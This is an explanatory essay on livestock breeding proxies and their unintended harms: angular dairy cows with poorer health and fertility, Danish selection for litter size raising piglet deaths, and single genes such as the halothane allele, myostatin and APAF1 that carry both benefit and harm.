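In 1936 many farmers kept no milk records, so they were feeding unprofitable cows without knowing it. In *Judging Dairy Cattle*, a University of Minnesota bulletin, Petersen and Searles (1936) told them that records were more accurate but that a good judge could eliminate most of the poor cows by eye. A cow can turn her feed into milk or beef, so Petersen and Searles took flesh on a milking cow as a sign that her feed was becoming beef instead of milk. Their first essential of a dairy shape was "absence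 of excess flesh".

This is close to resource allocation theory, except that Petersen and Searles counted the cow's reserves as waste. But they did not want her starved. Their scorecard gave nine of its 100 points mainly for leanness, but it also gave five for vigor and being "in good flesh but not beefy". They warned that an underfed beef cow has the same angular outline as a good dairy cow.

Angularity was a good guide to milk yield. In 159,700 American Holsteins, Dechow and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.49 between dairy form and milk yield, and a heritability of 0.25 for each. Falconer's ratio of correlated to direct response, rg × h1/h2, is therefore 0.49, so a farmer with no milk records who chose cows by their angularity could have made about half as much progress in milk as one who selected equally hard on records. Few other features would have worked. In a Virginia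 Tech thesis, *Importance of body conformation in predicting longevity and wearability of dairy cows*, most conformation traits in the daughters of 788 bulls were negatively correlated with the bulls' merit for milk, but dairy character was the exception, at +0.27.

Angularity was thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they really want. A breeder who already has milk records learns almost nothing more about milk from a cow's shape. On the estimates by Dechow and colleagues, the best possible selection index combining a cow's milk record with her dairy form score has a correlation of 0.501 with her true breeding value for milk, compared with 0.500 for the milk record alone.

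Judges kept rewarding angularity anyway. Dechow accepted that some preference for it may be justified at cattle shows, where judges have no production records, but saw no need for it in breeding when reliable records exist.

### More disease and later pregnancies

The first strong evidence on disease came from bulls with daughters on both sides of the Atlantic. *Genetic correlations among protein yield, productive life, and type traits* (Rogers, Banos and Sander-Nielsen, 1999) compared American conformation scores with Scandinavian disease evaluations, using 88 bulls for Denmark and 83 for Sweden. Because each bull's two sets of daughters lived in different countries, a badly run farm could not create a correlation by making the same cows both thin and sick. Most conformation traits had almost no correlation with disease, but dairy form had correlations of 0.34 to 0.73 with poorer health,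 and of 0.10 to 0.53 after adjustment for milk yield.

Dechow's dissertation added records of veterinary treatments in American herds and a further comparison with Denmark. In the table, a positive number means that cows with more of the trait have more of the problem.

| Problem | Animals | Genetic correlation with dairy form | Genetic correlation with body condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer days open | 159,700 US cows | 0.48 | −0.30 |
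| Displaced stomach | 5,872 US cows with health records | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| Metabolic disease | the same cows | 0.71 | −0.78 |
| Metabolic and digestive disease, first lactation | 71 bulls, Denmark | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| Foot and leg disease, first lactation | 71 bulls, Denmark | 0.44 | −0.09 |

The disease estimates are rough. Only about 110 of the American cows (1.9 percent) had a displaced stomach, and the standard errors of the genetic correlations in that data set averaged 0.31. The Danish comparison probably includes many of the same bulls that Rogers and his co-authors used, so it is not an independent test. Still, the direction was consistent, and adjusting for protein yield hardly changed the Danish results. Lack of fat does not seem to explain the foot trouble, which had almost no correlation with body condition. Angular cows also tend to have more sharply bent hocks, which may put more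 strain on their feet.

The fertility estimate is much firmer. At equal milk yield, the genetic correlation between dairy form and days open was still 0.38. Pryce, Coffey and Brotherstone (2000), in *The genetic relationship between calving interval, body condition score and linear type*, had found a similar correlation in Britain, 0.47, between angularity and calving interval.

Thinness seems to delay a cow's return to heat more than it prevents conception. In *Genetic Evaluation of Fertility Using Direct and Correlated Traits*, Wall, Brotherstone and colleagues (2003) used condition scores from 12,866 British cows and found a genetic correlation of −0.63 between body condition and days to first insemination. The correlation with calving interval was only −0.14, too small to distinguish from zero.

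### Was it the shape or the milk?

High-yielding cows are thin partly because they turn their reserves into milk, so the effects of thinness and high yield are hard to separate. *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*, a review from about 2006, suggests that selection for angular cows may have done more harm than selection for milk alone. It cites a study of Wisconsin Holsteins in which 83 percent of cows with a condition score of 2.5 or less were not ovulating, compared with 9 percent of those scoring 3.5 or more. Milk yield made little difference. Among cows giving 25 to 30 kg a day, 28 percent were not ovulating, compared with 26 percent of those giving 50 to 55 kg.

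The review's genetic argument is weaker. It relies on fertility being more strongly correlated with body condition than with milk, but in the large American data set the correlation was 0.38 with milk and −0.30 with body condition. Only dairy form had a stronger correlation, at 0.48. The total harm also depends on how hard breeders selected for each trait, and they selected much harder for milk.

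Selection for milk would have made cows thinner even without judges. After 25 years of the Minnesota experiment, the cows bred for milk were more angular than their unselected herdmates, as Dechow notes, citing *Responses of Yield and Conformation to Selection for Milk* (1993). He also found that adjusting for dairy form cut the genetic correlation between milk and days open from 0.38 to 0.22, and concluded that thinness probably accounts for most of the harm that selection for milk does to fertility. If so, the judges were adding to a change that selection for milk was already causing, though nobody has measured how much they added.

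Selecting for angularity was an inefficient way to get more milk. Estimates by Dechow and colleagues imply that one generation of selection in the example herd would add 2.3 days open if breeders chose on milk and 2.9 if they chose on dairy form. Choosing on dairy form would bring only half the extra milk, so each kilogram gained that way would add about 2.6 times as many days open.

### Hansen's case against large, thin cows

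In 2000 Leslie Hansen, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Consequences of selection for milk yield from a geneticist's viewpoint* that the favoured type of Holstein was too thin and too large, and that this harmed her health. Hansen did not object to cattle shows themselves. In Ag Proud's *Hansen named 2023 Dairy Shrine Guest of Honor*, he called showing the "fun hobby side" of the industry and commercial cows its "bread and butter".

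The evidence on size came from another selection experiment at Minnesota, which bred one line of Holsteins to be large and another to be small. *Productive life and reasons for disposal of Holstein cows* (Hansen, Cole and colleagues, 1999) reported no difference in production between the lines, and that the small cows needed fewer inseminations to conceive in their first lactation. Unlike angularity, then, size did not indicate more milk in this experiment. According to *Costs for health care of Holstein cows*, a later paper from the same project, the large cows also had shorter productive lives, and Mahoney and colleagues had reported in 1986 that they cost more in health care.

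Some of the judges' other preferences were good for cows. They favoured shallow, firmly attached udders, and cows with genes for such udders get less mastitis. In one line of cows selected for milk, the costs of metabolic and reproductive disease rose while the cost of mastitis stayed fairly constant. Dechow reports Hansen's suggestion that selection for better udders might explain the difference.

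### What the breed associations changed

Holstein Association USA began scoring body condition in the autumn of 1997. The first scores were uneven, and Dechow discarded those from 11 of 29 classifiers. The association helped pay for his research, and two of its staff co-authored the 2004 paper. Dechow advised giving dairy form less weight in the final score, because a strong preference for it might lead breeders to select less healthy cows. In 2005 the association gave dairy form a negative weight in the TPI.

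The show standard changed next. The Purebred Dairy Cattle Association, which represents the American breed associations, had published a common scorecard since 1943. In April 2009 its board merged "dairy character" and "body capacity" into a new category, "dairy strength", worth 25 of the 100 points. In the magazine Hoard's Dairyman that August, Ted Halbach, a judging coach at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explained that judges were to prefer cows with open frames and enough substance to stay healthy through several lactations of high production. The new card also reduced the points for height, because cows had grown too tall for their stalls and were at greater risk of injury.

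As a compromise, judges now had to consider whether a cow's body condition suited her stage of lactation, but they still had to give major consideration to "general openness and angularity". Six points still went to lean thighs, a lean neck and sharp withers (the ridge between the shoulder blades). Mississippi State University Extension's judging guide (2024) still includes the 25-point category for dairy strength.

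In 2016, members of the World Holstein Friesian Federation agreed to score angularity independently of body condition, so that the correlation between the two should be about zero. The trait is now called "rib structure". De Jong (2026) reports in *Overview on genetic correlations between countries for conformation traits* that many countries have not fully made the change. Several still score the openness of the ribs, which is not part of the new definition. The average genetic correlation between countries for this trait has fallen from 0.77 in 2007 to 0.71. Germany, which now submits only scores under the new definition, has one of the lowest averages, at 0.61. A bull's evaluation for "rib structure" may therefore still partly reward thin daughters, depending on where classifiers scored them.

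Twenty countries now take part in the international evaluation of body condition. Wall and colleagues used body condition as an early predictor in a planned British fertility index, since a classifier can score it long before a cow's next calving. In the American data, condition scores added almost nothing to predictions of days open when dairy form scores were available. Holstein Association USA has since turned to more direct measures. It announced in *The Pulse* (2020) that it was dropping the negative weight on dairy form, raising the weight on productive life from 4 to 5 percent, and adding an index of six major diseases at 2 percent. The weight on fertility stayed at 13 percent.

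The national index, Net Merit, has included body size since 2000 to account for the cost of feeding and housing bigger cows, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cow Talk with an Expert* (2014). By 2025, body weight counted for −11 percent of the index, penalizing heavier cows, the trade magazine The Bullvine reports. This could partly bring back the preference for thin cows, because the thinner of two cows with the same frame weighs less.

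Williams reports in *The importance of linear type traits in Irish Holstein-Friesian cows* that Irish cows have become shorter, shallower and less angular over 20 years. In Britain, however, average body weight is still rising, although farmers tell geneticists that they don't want bigger cows.

### Was it a side effect at all?

Thinness was partly a correlated response to selection for milk, as the Minnesota herd showed. But breeders also selected for it directly, and to that extent it was not a side effect. They considered it a merit rather than a harm they were accepting in exchange for milk.

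The side effects were late pregnancies and disease. The fertility problem was named in advance. In 1986 Dadati, Kennedy and Burnside published genetic correlations of 0.43 and 0.38 between calving interval and two scores for dairy character in Canadian Holsteins. These pointed to longer calving intervals in cows bred for dairy character, before most of the lengthening occurred in the northeastern United States. The higher health costs of large cows were also in print in 1986, before the dramatic increase in height that Halbach dated to the 15 years before 2009.

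The risk of disease could probably have been inferred earlier, but it seems no one stated it until 1999, when Rogers and his co-authors wrote that selection for higher dairy form would increase disease. By the early 1980s, researchers had linked ketosis to a shortage of energy after calving, and a thin cow has less energy in reserve. But vets normally associated metabolic disease with cows that were too fat at calving, so a thin cow could easily have looked safer.

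## Why did selecting for larger litters raise piglet deaths?

In 1951, Lerner and Dempster expected that selecting hens for egg number would harm some part of reproduction that breeders did not count, such as hatching. Much the same happened in pigs from about 1990, when breeders selected sows for the number of piglets per litter, including those born dead, and a growing share of the piglets died.

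Litter size was an attractive target because it is easy to record and valuable to farmers, but its heritability is only about 0.1. Pedersen, Berg and colleagues report in *Pattegrisdødelighed i DK* (Aarhus University, 2010) that when Danish breeders began selecting for litter size in the early 1990s, they had little evidence that direct selection could raise it. In *Genetic and phenotypic time trends of litter size, piglet mortality* (2023), Knap, Knol and colleagues, who work for breeding companies and industry bodies, credit the breakthrough in selecting for litter size to best linear unbiased prediction, a statistical method that estimates breeding values from the records of an animal and its relatives.

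### From extra eggs to dead piglets

A sow can have a larger litter by releasing more eggs or by losing fewer embryos. Selection has greatly increased the number of eggs released, to averages of 25 to 30 per cycle, according to *Relationship Between the Estimated Breeding Values for Litter Traits at Birth*. The capacity of the womb has not increased to match. Five weeks into pregnancy, the embryos of sows that released more eggs have shorter placentas, and in young sows the embryos also vary more in weight.

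Some of the crowded foetuses die early, but by then they have interfered with their littermates' placentas, so the survivors may be small even if the final litter is not especially large. Small piglets are often immature too, with underdeveloped organs and blood that carries less oxygen.

Birth is the most dangerous stage. A larger litter takes longer to deliver, and a piglet that spends too long in the birth canal runs short of oxygen, which can kill it or leave it too weak to live long. A newborn piglet also has to keep warm and quickly find a teat to get colostrum, the first milk, which contains antibodies. Pedersen and colleagues attribute deaths after birth about equally to crushing by the sow, hunger or cold, and disease. These causes overlap, since some crushed piglets are underweight and have no milk in their stomachs.

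Sows usually have 14 teats, according to the news site Sentient Media, but Danish sows now average almost 19 live piglets per litter. *Welfare of pigs on farm*, a 2022 assessment by the European Food Safety Authority, notes that selecting for larger litters does not bring a matching increase in working teats. Farmers move the surplus piglets to nurse sows, which then spend longer confined in crates.

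### Fourteen generations in Nebraska

In an experiment published in 1999, University of Nebraska researchers tracked losses from egg to weaning. For 11 generations, they selected pigs on an index of ovulation rate and embryo survival, using surgery to count the eggs released and the foetuses at day 50 of pregnancy. For three more generations, they selected for the number of fully formed piglets at birth, alive or dead. They also kept an unselected control line.

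| Stage | Gain in the selected line after 11 generations |
|---|---|
| Eggs released | +7.4 |
| Foetuses at day 50 | +3.8 |
| Fully formed piglets at birth | +2.3 |
| Piglets born alive | +1.1 |

After 14 generations, the selected sows had 3.0 more fully formed piglets per litter but only 1.4 more live ones, because stillbirths rose by 1.6. The number weaned fell, and total litter weight at weaning did not change significantly.

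Selection was probably not the only cause. The selected line was also more inbred, which may have contributed to the late foetal deaths, stillbirths and low birth weights. Selecting directly on ovulation rate also probably overcrowds the womb more than selecting on litter size. But ovulation rate and foetus number both had positive genetic correlations with stillbirths, and the researchers advised breeders to select for the number of live piglets instead, perhaps along with their weight.

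Selection had already raised ovulation rate in a 1979 experiment, but litter size increased less than expected. Lamberson, Johnson and colleagues (1991), in *Direct responses to selection for increased litter size, decreased age at puberty*, described nine generations of selection for ovulation rate, followed by eight in which some lines were selected for litter size.

### What the correlations showed, and when

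*Relationship between litter size and perinatal and pre-weaning survival in pigs* (Lund, Puonti and colleagues, 2002) analysed the first litters of about 41,700 Finnish sows and separated the effects of a piglet's own genes from those of its mother's genes. In the Landrace breed, the mother's genetic effects on litter size and on her piglets' survival from birth to three weeks had a correlation of −0.39. By the correlated-response formula, selecting for total number born would reduce survival. In Yorkshires, the correlation was not significant.

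Danish estimates published in 2007, from about 16,000 litters, also gave negative genetic correlations between total born and survival. Total born was a poor proxy for the number of piglets a farmer could wean, since its genetic correlation with the number alive at three weeks was 0.29 in Landrace and 0.56 in Yorkshire. Because the heritabilities were similar, selecting Landrace sows on total born would increase the number alive at three weeks only about 30 percent as fast as selecting on that number directly.

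Other estimates are weaker. *Estimation of genetic associations between reproduction and production* reports a correlation of 0.21 (standard error 0.11) between the total number of piglets born per litter and the percentage stillborn in a line bred to produce mothers.

Large litters do not always have high mortality. French and other breeders imported Chinese Meishan pigs in the 1980s because the breed combined large litters with good survival. Knap and colleagues cite French data in which Meishans averaged 15.1 piglets per litter, with 6.8 percent dying around birth and 10.6 percent afterwards. Danish sows had almost the same litter size in 2005, but lost 11.4 percent around birth and 12.8 percent afterwards.

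Most of these estimates came too late to serve as warnings. Denmark added total number born to its breeding goal in 1993. By the late 1990s, an evaluation of the programme had found larger litters, lighter and more uneven piglets, and more stillbirths. The Nebraska results and the Finnish correlation appeared after the Danish sows had started to change. Vonnahme (2002) noted that what was known about the limits on litter size came from a few university herds, while the biology of the prolific commercial lines was still unknown.

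### Denmark changes what it counts

In 2004, Danish breeders switched from selecting for the total number of piglets born to selecting for the number alive on day five. Most deaths occur before then, and this count had a genetic correlation of 0.995 with the number alive at three weeks, so waiting longer would have added little. The change also did not slow progress in growth, because it replaced one litter count with another, whereas adding a trait to a selection index takes weight from the others.

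The geneticists expected survival to improve slightly as litters grew. Pedersen and colleagues found in 2010 that mortality on ordinary farms had stopped rising but had not fallen. But in *Selection for increased number of piglets at day five after farrowing* (2013), Nielsen, Su and colleagues reported larger litters and lower mortality in the breeding stock of both Danish sow breeds. Deaths by day five fell by 5.9 percent in one breed and 4.7 percent in the other. Genetic progress takes some years to reach ordinary farms, which may explain part of the difference.

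The new measure also had a flaw, because a breeder can raise the number of piglets alive at day five either by reducing deaths or by producing enough extra piglets to outnumber the extra deaths. Suppose one sow has 16 piglets and loses two by day five, while another has 20 and loses five. The second sow scores higher, 15 to 14, although she loses 25 percent of her piglets and the first loses 12.5 percent.

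Zaalberg, Villumsen and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Selection for Lower Mortality in Organic Pigs*, showed in simulations that breeders could do better by selecting on total born and number dead as separate traits. Danish breeders adopted a similar approach in 2022, selecting on total born and survival rate. In 2010, Pedersen and colleagues had already called adding survival to the index an obvious option and noted that the necessary data seemed to be available.

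### More weaned and more dead

The table shows figures from Danish farms. The 1992 figures come from Knap and colleagues, the 2009 figures from Pedersen and colleagues, and the rest from the industry's annual statistics, *Landsgennemsnit for produktivitet i produktionen af grise i 2025* (Hyttel, 2026). The mix of herds covered changed over time, so small differences between years mean little.

| Year | Born per litter, alive or dead | Weaned per litter | Died per litter | Share that died | Deaths per 100 weaned |
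|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 2.1 | 18% | 22 |
| 2009 | 16.1 | 12.2 | 3.9 | 24% | 32 |
| 2016 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 21% | 27 |
| 2021 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 4.7 | 23% | 31 |
| 2025 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 4.2 | 20% | 26 |

Between 1992 and 2009, sows gained 4.6 piglets per litter. About 2.8 of these lived to weaning and 1.8 died, a death rate of about 40 percent, more than twice the old average. Farmers still weaned more piglets per litter. With 16.1 piglets per litter, overall mortality would have had to reach 42 percent before they weaned fewer than in 1992. A farmer who tracked only the number weaned would have seen steady improvement while deaths per litter nearly doubled.

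Pedersen and colleagues blame selection for larger litters for a large part of the rise in piglet deaths up to 2004, but suspect that a change in housing contributed a little. More farms had begun keeping pregnant sows loose and then confining them to give birth, which stresses them.

The records are also unreliable about when the piglets died. Recorded stillbirths rose from 6.2 percent in 1992 to 11.4 percent in 2005, while recorded deaths after birth hardly changed. Farmers usually count any piglet they find dead at the first check as stillborn. When researchers examined the dead piglets from 87 Danish litters, they found that only 5.2 percent of all the piglets born had been stillborn. Many piglets recorded as stillborn had probably lived for minutes or hours, and Pedersen and colleagues think that piglets that die after birth suffer considerably.

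The industry defends prolific sows by arguing that they make pork cheaper and less polluting, because farmers need fewer of them. Knap and colleagues report that the sow herd in most European countries has shrunk by 25 percent since 2000, while the number of pigs slaughtered has risen by a similar proportion. They also argue that when breeders select for survival along with litter size, fewer piglets die for a given amount of pork. In their own companies' data, piglets in larger litters died at a higher rate every year, but the overall death rate fell over two decades even as litters grew.

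These are real benefits, and the Danish figures support the second argument for the years since 2009, but not for the whole period. In 2025, farmers weaned far more piglets per sow than before effective selection for litter size began, yet 26 piglets died for every 100 weaned, up from 22.

Mortality also rose under the day-five measure, from 22.0 percent in 2018 to 23.4 percent in 2021, while the number of piglets weaned per litter rose from 14.9 to 15.1. Mortality has fallen every year since. The 2022 change to the breeding goal can explain only part of that fall, because new selection reaches ordinary farms slowly. Extra warmth and close attention to newborn piglets can also reduce deaths, provided the piglets then get enough milk until weaning, according to a new research review described by Bønløkke (2026) in *Aarhus Universitet*.

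### An election about pigs

Piglet deaths became a major issue in Denmark's 2026 election, which some people called the "pig election". Campaigners often said that 25,000 piglets died every day, a figure that had already appeared in the press in 2010. *Hvor kommer tallet om 25.000 døde grise fra?* (Bønløkke, 2026) reports that an industry director later explained the figure as an estimate based on the national average. The animal welfare group Dyrenes Beskyttelse calculated a figure of 24,137 using the 2025 mortality rate, according to B.T.'s *Dødeligheden blandt pattegrise faldt en anelse sidste år* (2026). The group's director was unimpressed by the decline in the mortality rate because it had gone up and down before. *Inspections of pig welfare*, a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, gives a higher rate of around 25 percent, citing industry figures from 2024.

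Euromeat News' *Intensive breeding has never been something Danish agriculture pursues* reports that, during the campaign, the industry said it now bred for vigorous animals and no longer for larger litters. Litters have nevertheless kept growing, by 2.6 piglets since 2016, and the total number of piglets born is still one of the two litter traits that breeders select for.

The new government promised to end "extreme breeding". One pig farmer asked whether he should put a note in front of the sow saying "max. 12 foetuses" (Krøll, 2026, *Griseproducent raser mod regeringsgrundlaget*). An industry leader said new requirements would raise the price of pork (Hougaard, 2026, *Nye krav til landbruget kan gøre kødet dyrere*). In September, the government banned conventional producers from building or expanding pig farms for 12 months (B.T., 2026, *Regeringen indfører midlertidigt stop for ny svineproduktion*).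 The ban limits the number of pigs but does not change how breeders select them.

The promise is also hard to interpret. Resilience (2026) describes "extreme breeding" as vaguely defined, apparently meaning efforts to increase the number of piglets weaned per sow. That would be a poor definition, because the number weaned also rises when fewer piglets die. In 2025 it rose by 1.3 per sow, mostly because survival improved. A limit on the total number of piglets born, or a required survival rate, would address the harm more directly.

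### The verdict

When Danish breeders began selecting for total born in 1993, they could have predicted the harm from what was already known, but no known publication had specified that commercial selection for litter size would raise the death rate. Experiments had shown that extra eggs did not produce a matching number of piglets, and selecting on a count that included dead piglets obviously did not reward keeping them alive.

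From the late 1990s, pig breeders knew about the harm and accepted it, but they soon responded. Danish breeders switched to counting the piglets alive on day five within about five years of seeing the problem, and in 2002 French breeders replaced total born with number born alive and number of working teats. By comparison, American dairy breeders took 23 years to act on Philipsson's warning about fertility. However, the pig breeders' first correction was incomplete, and Danish breeders kept the day-five count for 18 years.

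## What happens when one gene carries both the benefit and the harm?

Litter size, milk yield and fertility each depend on many genes with small effects, so a measured genetic correlation between two such traits often predicts fairly well, for a few generations, how selecting for one will change the other. But a few genes have alleles with effects so large that breeders favour the animals carrying them without knowing the alleles exist. Such an allele can become common within a few generations. If it also harms animals that inherit two copies, the harm becomes common too, and earlier estimates of genetic correlations may not have revealed it.

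### Why the harm appears late

Most harms of this kind are recessive, meaning that an animal suffers only if it inherits the defective allele from both parents. Animals with one copy, called carriers, look healthy. If the allele has a frequency of q and mating is random, a fraction q² of the young inherit two copies. When q is 0.01, that is one animal in 10,000.

The table follows a made-up pig population in which an allele makes pigs leaner, whether they have one copy or two. Breeders are twice as likely to breed from these leaner pigs as from the others, and the harm does not stop pigs with two copies from breeding.

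| Generation | Allele frequency | Carriers | Pigs with two copies | Contribution to genetic covariance (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 7% | 1 in 700 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 13% | 1 in 200 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 22% | 1 in 65 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 32% | 1 in 25 | 260 |

The last column shows why the usual statistics don't reveal the harm at first. The contribution is again 2q(1 − q) times the product of the gene's two effects, but here the effects also depend on q. An extra copy makes a pig leaner only if its other copy is normal, which has probability 1 − q, and does harm only if the other copy is defective, which has probability q. The contribution is therefore proportional to [q(1 − q)]². This is tiny while the allele is rare, so a geneticist who estimated the correlation between leanness and survival in generation 0 would have learned almost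 nothing about the allele.

If the harm reduces breeding, the allele eventually stops spreading. Suppose animals with no copies are a fraction s less likely than carriers to become parents, and animals with two copies are a fraction t less likely. The allele then settles at a frequency of s/(s + t), a result geneticists call balancing selection. A milder harm can affect far more animals because it lets the allele become more common. If s is 0.10 and two copies are always fatal (t = 1), the frequency settles at 0.09 and fewer than 1 percent of embryos die. If t is only 0.20, the frequency settles at 0.33 and 11 percent of animals have two copies.

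In *Balancing Selection for Deleterious Alleles in Livestock*, Derks and Steensma (2021) collected 18 examples of alleles that benefit animals with one copy but harm those with two. They expect that many more remain undiscovered.

### Pigs that died of stress

A muscle contracts when calcium flows through a channel out of a store inside its cells, and relaxes when the cells pump the calcium back. In pigs with two copies of the halothane allele, the channel opens too easily, which causes porcine stress syndrome. *Diagnosis for porcine malignant hyperthermia* lists transport, restraint, mating, giving birth, fighting and humid heat among the triggers. During an episode, the muscles contract and burn fuel uncontrollably, producing heat and lactic acid, while narrowed blood vessels near the skin keep the heat in. The pig can die quickly.

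Slaughter can set off the same reaction. The muscle becomes acidic while it is still hot, which damages its proteins, so the meat becomes pale and soft and leaks water.

The allele also makes pigs more muscular. In one South African comparison, the ham made up 23.7 percent of the carcass in normal pigs and 24.7 percent in carriers, though backfat did not differ significantly. The ham was 71.1 percent lean in normal pigs and 73.6 percent lean in pigs with two copies. The meat's pH after slaughter averaged 6.3 in normal pigs, 5.9 in carriers and 5.4 in pigs with two copies. The sudden deaths are recessive, but a single copy is enough to reduce meat quality somewhat.

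Researchers recognised the pale, watery meat in 1953, according to *Genome-wide detection and characterization of positive selection in Korean Native Black Pig*. *Diagnosis for porcine malignant hyperthermia* cites a report from that year on exertion as a trigger, and a 1968 paper on porcine stress syndrome. *The Porcine, Pale, Soft, Exudative Muscle Condition*, which cites work up to 1972, describes the syndrome as increasingly common in Pietrain, Landrace and Poland China pigs. By then it was a major economic problem in many countries. *Malignant hyperthermia in Sus scrofa (pig)*, an entry in OMIA, a database of inherited animal disorders, attributes the increase partly to strong selection for leanness.

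The gene is named after halothane, an anaesthetic gas that triggers the reaction. In 1974, Eikelenboom and Minkema described a non-lethal test in which young pigs breathe the gas and susceptible ones react. Between 1975 and 1978, three research groups reported that the reaction was inherited as a recessive trait.

Webb, in *The incidence of halothane sensitivity in British pigs*, gave three-minute halothane tests to 2,998 pigs from British breeding herds. Among the 1,538 Landrace pigs, 11 percent reacted, with herds ranging from 0 to 23 percent. If the pigs had mated at random, 11 percent with two copies of the allele would imply an allele frequency of about 0.33, with 44 percent of pigs carrying one copy. MacLennan and O'Brien give a wider range for susceptibility, from less than 1 percent of a herd to more than 90 percent, depending on breed and strain.

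None of Webb's 764 Large Whites reacted to the gas, but the breed could still have included many carriers, which the test cannot detect. If 0.4 percent of the breed had two copies of the gene, a sample of that size would contain no reactors about one time in 20, and about 12 percent of the breed would be carriers.

This also makes culling reactors a slow remedy. Even if carriers had no advantage, culling every reactor would lower the allele frequency only from q to q/(1 + q) each generation. Lowering it from 0.33 to 0.10 would take seven generations, after which 1 percent of pigs would still react and 18 percent would be carriers. Reaching 0.01 would take another 90 generations.

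Human geneticists solved this problem while investigating why some patients have a similar reaction to anaesthetics. Fujii and colleagues (1991), in *Identification of a mutation in porcine ryanodine receptor associated with malignant hyperthermia*, found a single-letter change in RYR1, the gene for the calcium channel. The change replaces one of the channel protein's 5,035 amino acids. It was present in five lean, heavily muscled breeds, and the DNA around it suggested a common origin, so the harm in all five probably began with a single mutation in one pig.

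A DNA test can identify carriers, so breeders willing to give up the lean carriers could clear the allele from a herd in one generation. According to OMIA, such tests removed it from most of the world's pig populations in about ten years. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* reports that the mutation was once present in half of the pigs arriving dead or dying at American packing plants. By 2006, about 5 percent of dead and non-ambulatory pigs carried it. Those figures track the allele's disappearance, not how far deaths fell. Many pigs with normal RYR1 genes also react to halothane or collapse after handling.

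Breeders also had a reason to keep the allele. Mating a boar that has two copies to a sow that has none produces only carriers, which have more muscle and little risk of the full syndrome. *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production in Nero Siciliano* traces the allele in commercial breeds to Pietrain boars, which breeders used to reduce backfat. But carriers' meat is still more acidic than normal. According to Virginia Tech, about 16 percent of American pork was pale, soft and watery in the 1990s, and the halothane gene was one cause.

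Some pigs still carry the allele. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* found it at a frequency of 0.21 in the Krškopolje breed, probably because of past crossing with German Landrace. Even the Duroc pig whose DNA serves as the reference genome for the species has the mutation.

The stress deaths were a surprise at first because nothing known in 1950 linked lean pork to a faulty calcium channel. By the 1970s, breeders could see which breeds were dying, but many kept selecting for leanness. Routine measurement of meat acidity would have caught the problem before the gas test existed. Based on the South African figures, a carrier boar's offspring from normal sows would have an average pH about 0.2 lower than other pigs. Measuring a few dozen carcasses per boar might have been enough to show this difference, and breeders could have identified carrier boars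 that a gas test would have passed.

### Double-muscled cattle

Myostatin is a protein that limits muscle growth. Cattle without a working copy of its gene grow far more muscle, a condition called double muscling. Breeders had selected for the bulging hindquarters it produces long before 1997, when geneticists traced the condition to mutations in the myostatin gene.

Van Marle-Köster and Visser report that losing myostatin also lowers fertility, makes calving harder and reduces calf survival. In the Belgian Blue, a beef breed in which double muscling became the standard, calving is so difficult that farmers routinely deliver calves by caesarean. Surgery has removed a natural limit on how muscular the breed can become, as artificial insemination did for how heavy turkeys can become.

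The review describes double muscling as an inadvertent result of selection for meat yield. That may be true where breeders favoured muscular carriers without knowing about the gene, but Belgian Blue breeders wanted animals with two copies of the variant. They could see the hard calvings, which Ménissier had warned about by about 1978, and accepted them. They would have learned little from a DNA test, though in other breeds a test lets farmers keep muscular carriers and avoid mating them to each other.

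Some Belgian Blues also carry mutations in another gene, MRC2. One defective copy adds muscle, but calves with two have crooked tails, stunted growth and misshapen skulls. Derks and Steensma report that 25 percent of the breed were carriers. At that rate, random mating would give about 1.6 percent of calves two defective copies. Breeders already prized extreme muscle and could not easily tell how much of it came from MRC2.

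Pigs have a harmful myostatin mutation too. In a Large White population it reached a frequency of 22 percent because carriers have more muscle and less fat, while pigs with two copies suffer from leg weakness. *Balancing selection at a premature stop mutation in the myostatin gene* notes that geneticists had already found significant genetic correlations between leg weakness and production traits such as muscle depth. Such a correlation usually suggests many genes with small antagonistic effects, which breeders can only select against gradually. If one gene is responsible for much of it, breeders can reduce leg weakness much faster with a DNA test.

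### The bull behind half a million lost pregnancies

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic mutation from one bull caused loss of 500,000 calves*. About 14 percent of the Holstein genome now comes from him. He carried one broken copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need for the orderly death of surplus cells. Embryos with two broken copies die, mostly between 60 and 200 days of gestation.

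*Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* gives an estimate of 525,000 abortions worldwide over 35 years, at a loss of $420 million. The calculation assumes 4.5 percent of animals are carriers, so each parent has a 2.25 percent chance of passing on the mutation, and both do so in about one pregnancy in 2,000. With 30 million cows, that is 15,000 abortions a year, each costing $800.

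This figure is rough and could well be too low. More than 8 percent of American Holsteins were carriers in the 1980s and 1990s, which would mean about 48,000 abortions a year, because the loss rises with the square of the carrier frequency. But breeders avoid mating close relatives, which reduces the number of embryos with two copies. In one set of 58,453 Holsteins, geneticists expected 30 animals with two copies under random mating but only 23 from the actual matings.

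The same researchers valued Chief's contribution at $30 billion in extra milk, about 70 times the loss. That figure overstates his benefit because it is the price of the milk without the cost of feeding the cows subtracted, and because it is measured against an average bull of 1962, when breeders would more likely have used the next best bull. Even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, it would still be about seven times the estimated loss.

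But as far as anyone knows, cows that carry Chief's APAF1 mutation give no more milk than other cows, and the mutation spread because Chief also passed on many good genes. Breeders could therefore remove the harm and keep the benefit, which was impossible with double muscling. By 2015, selection had cut the share of carriers to 2 percent.

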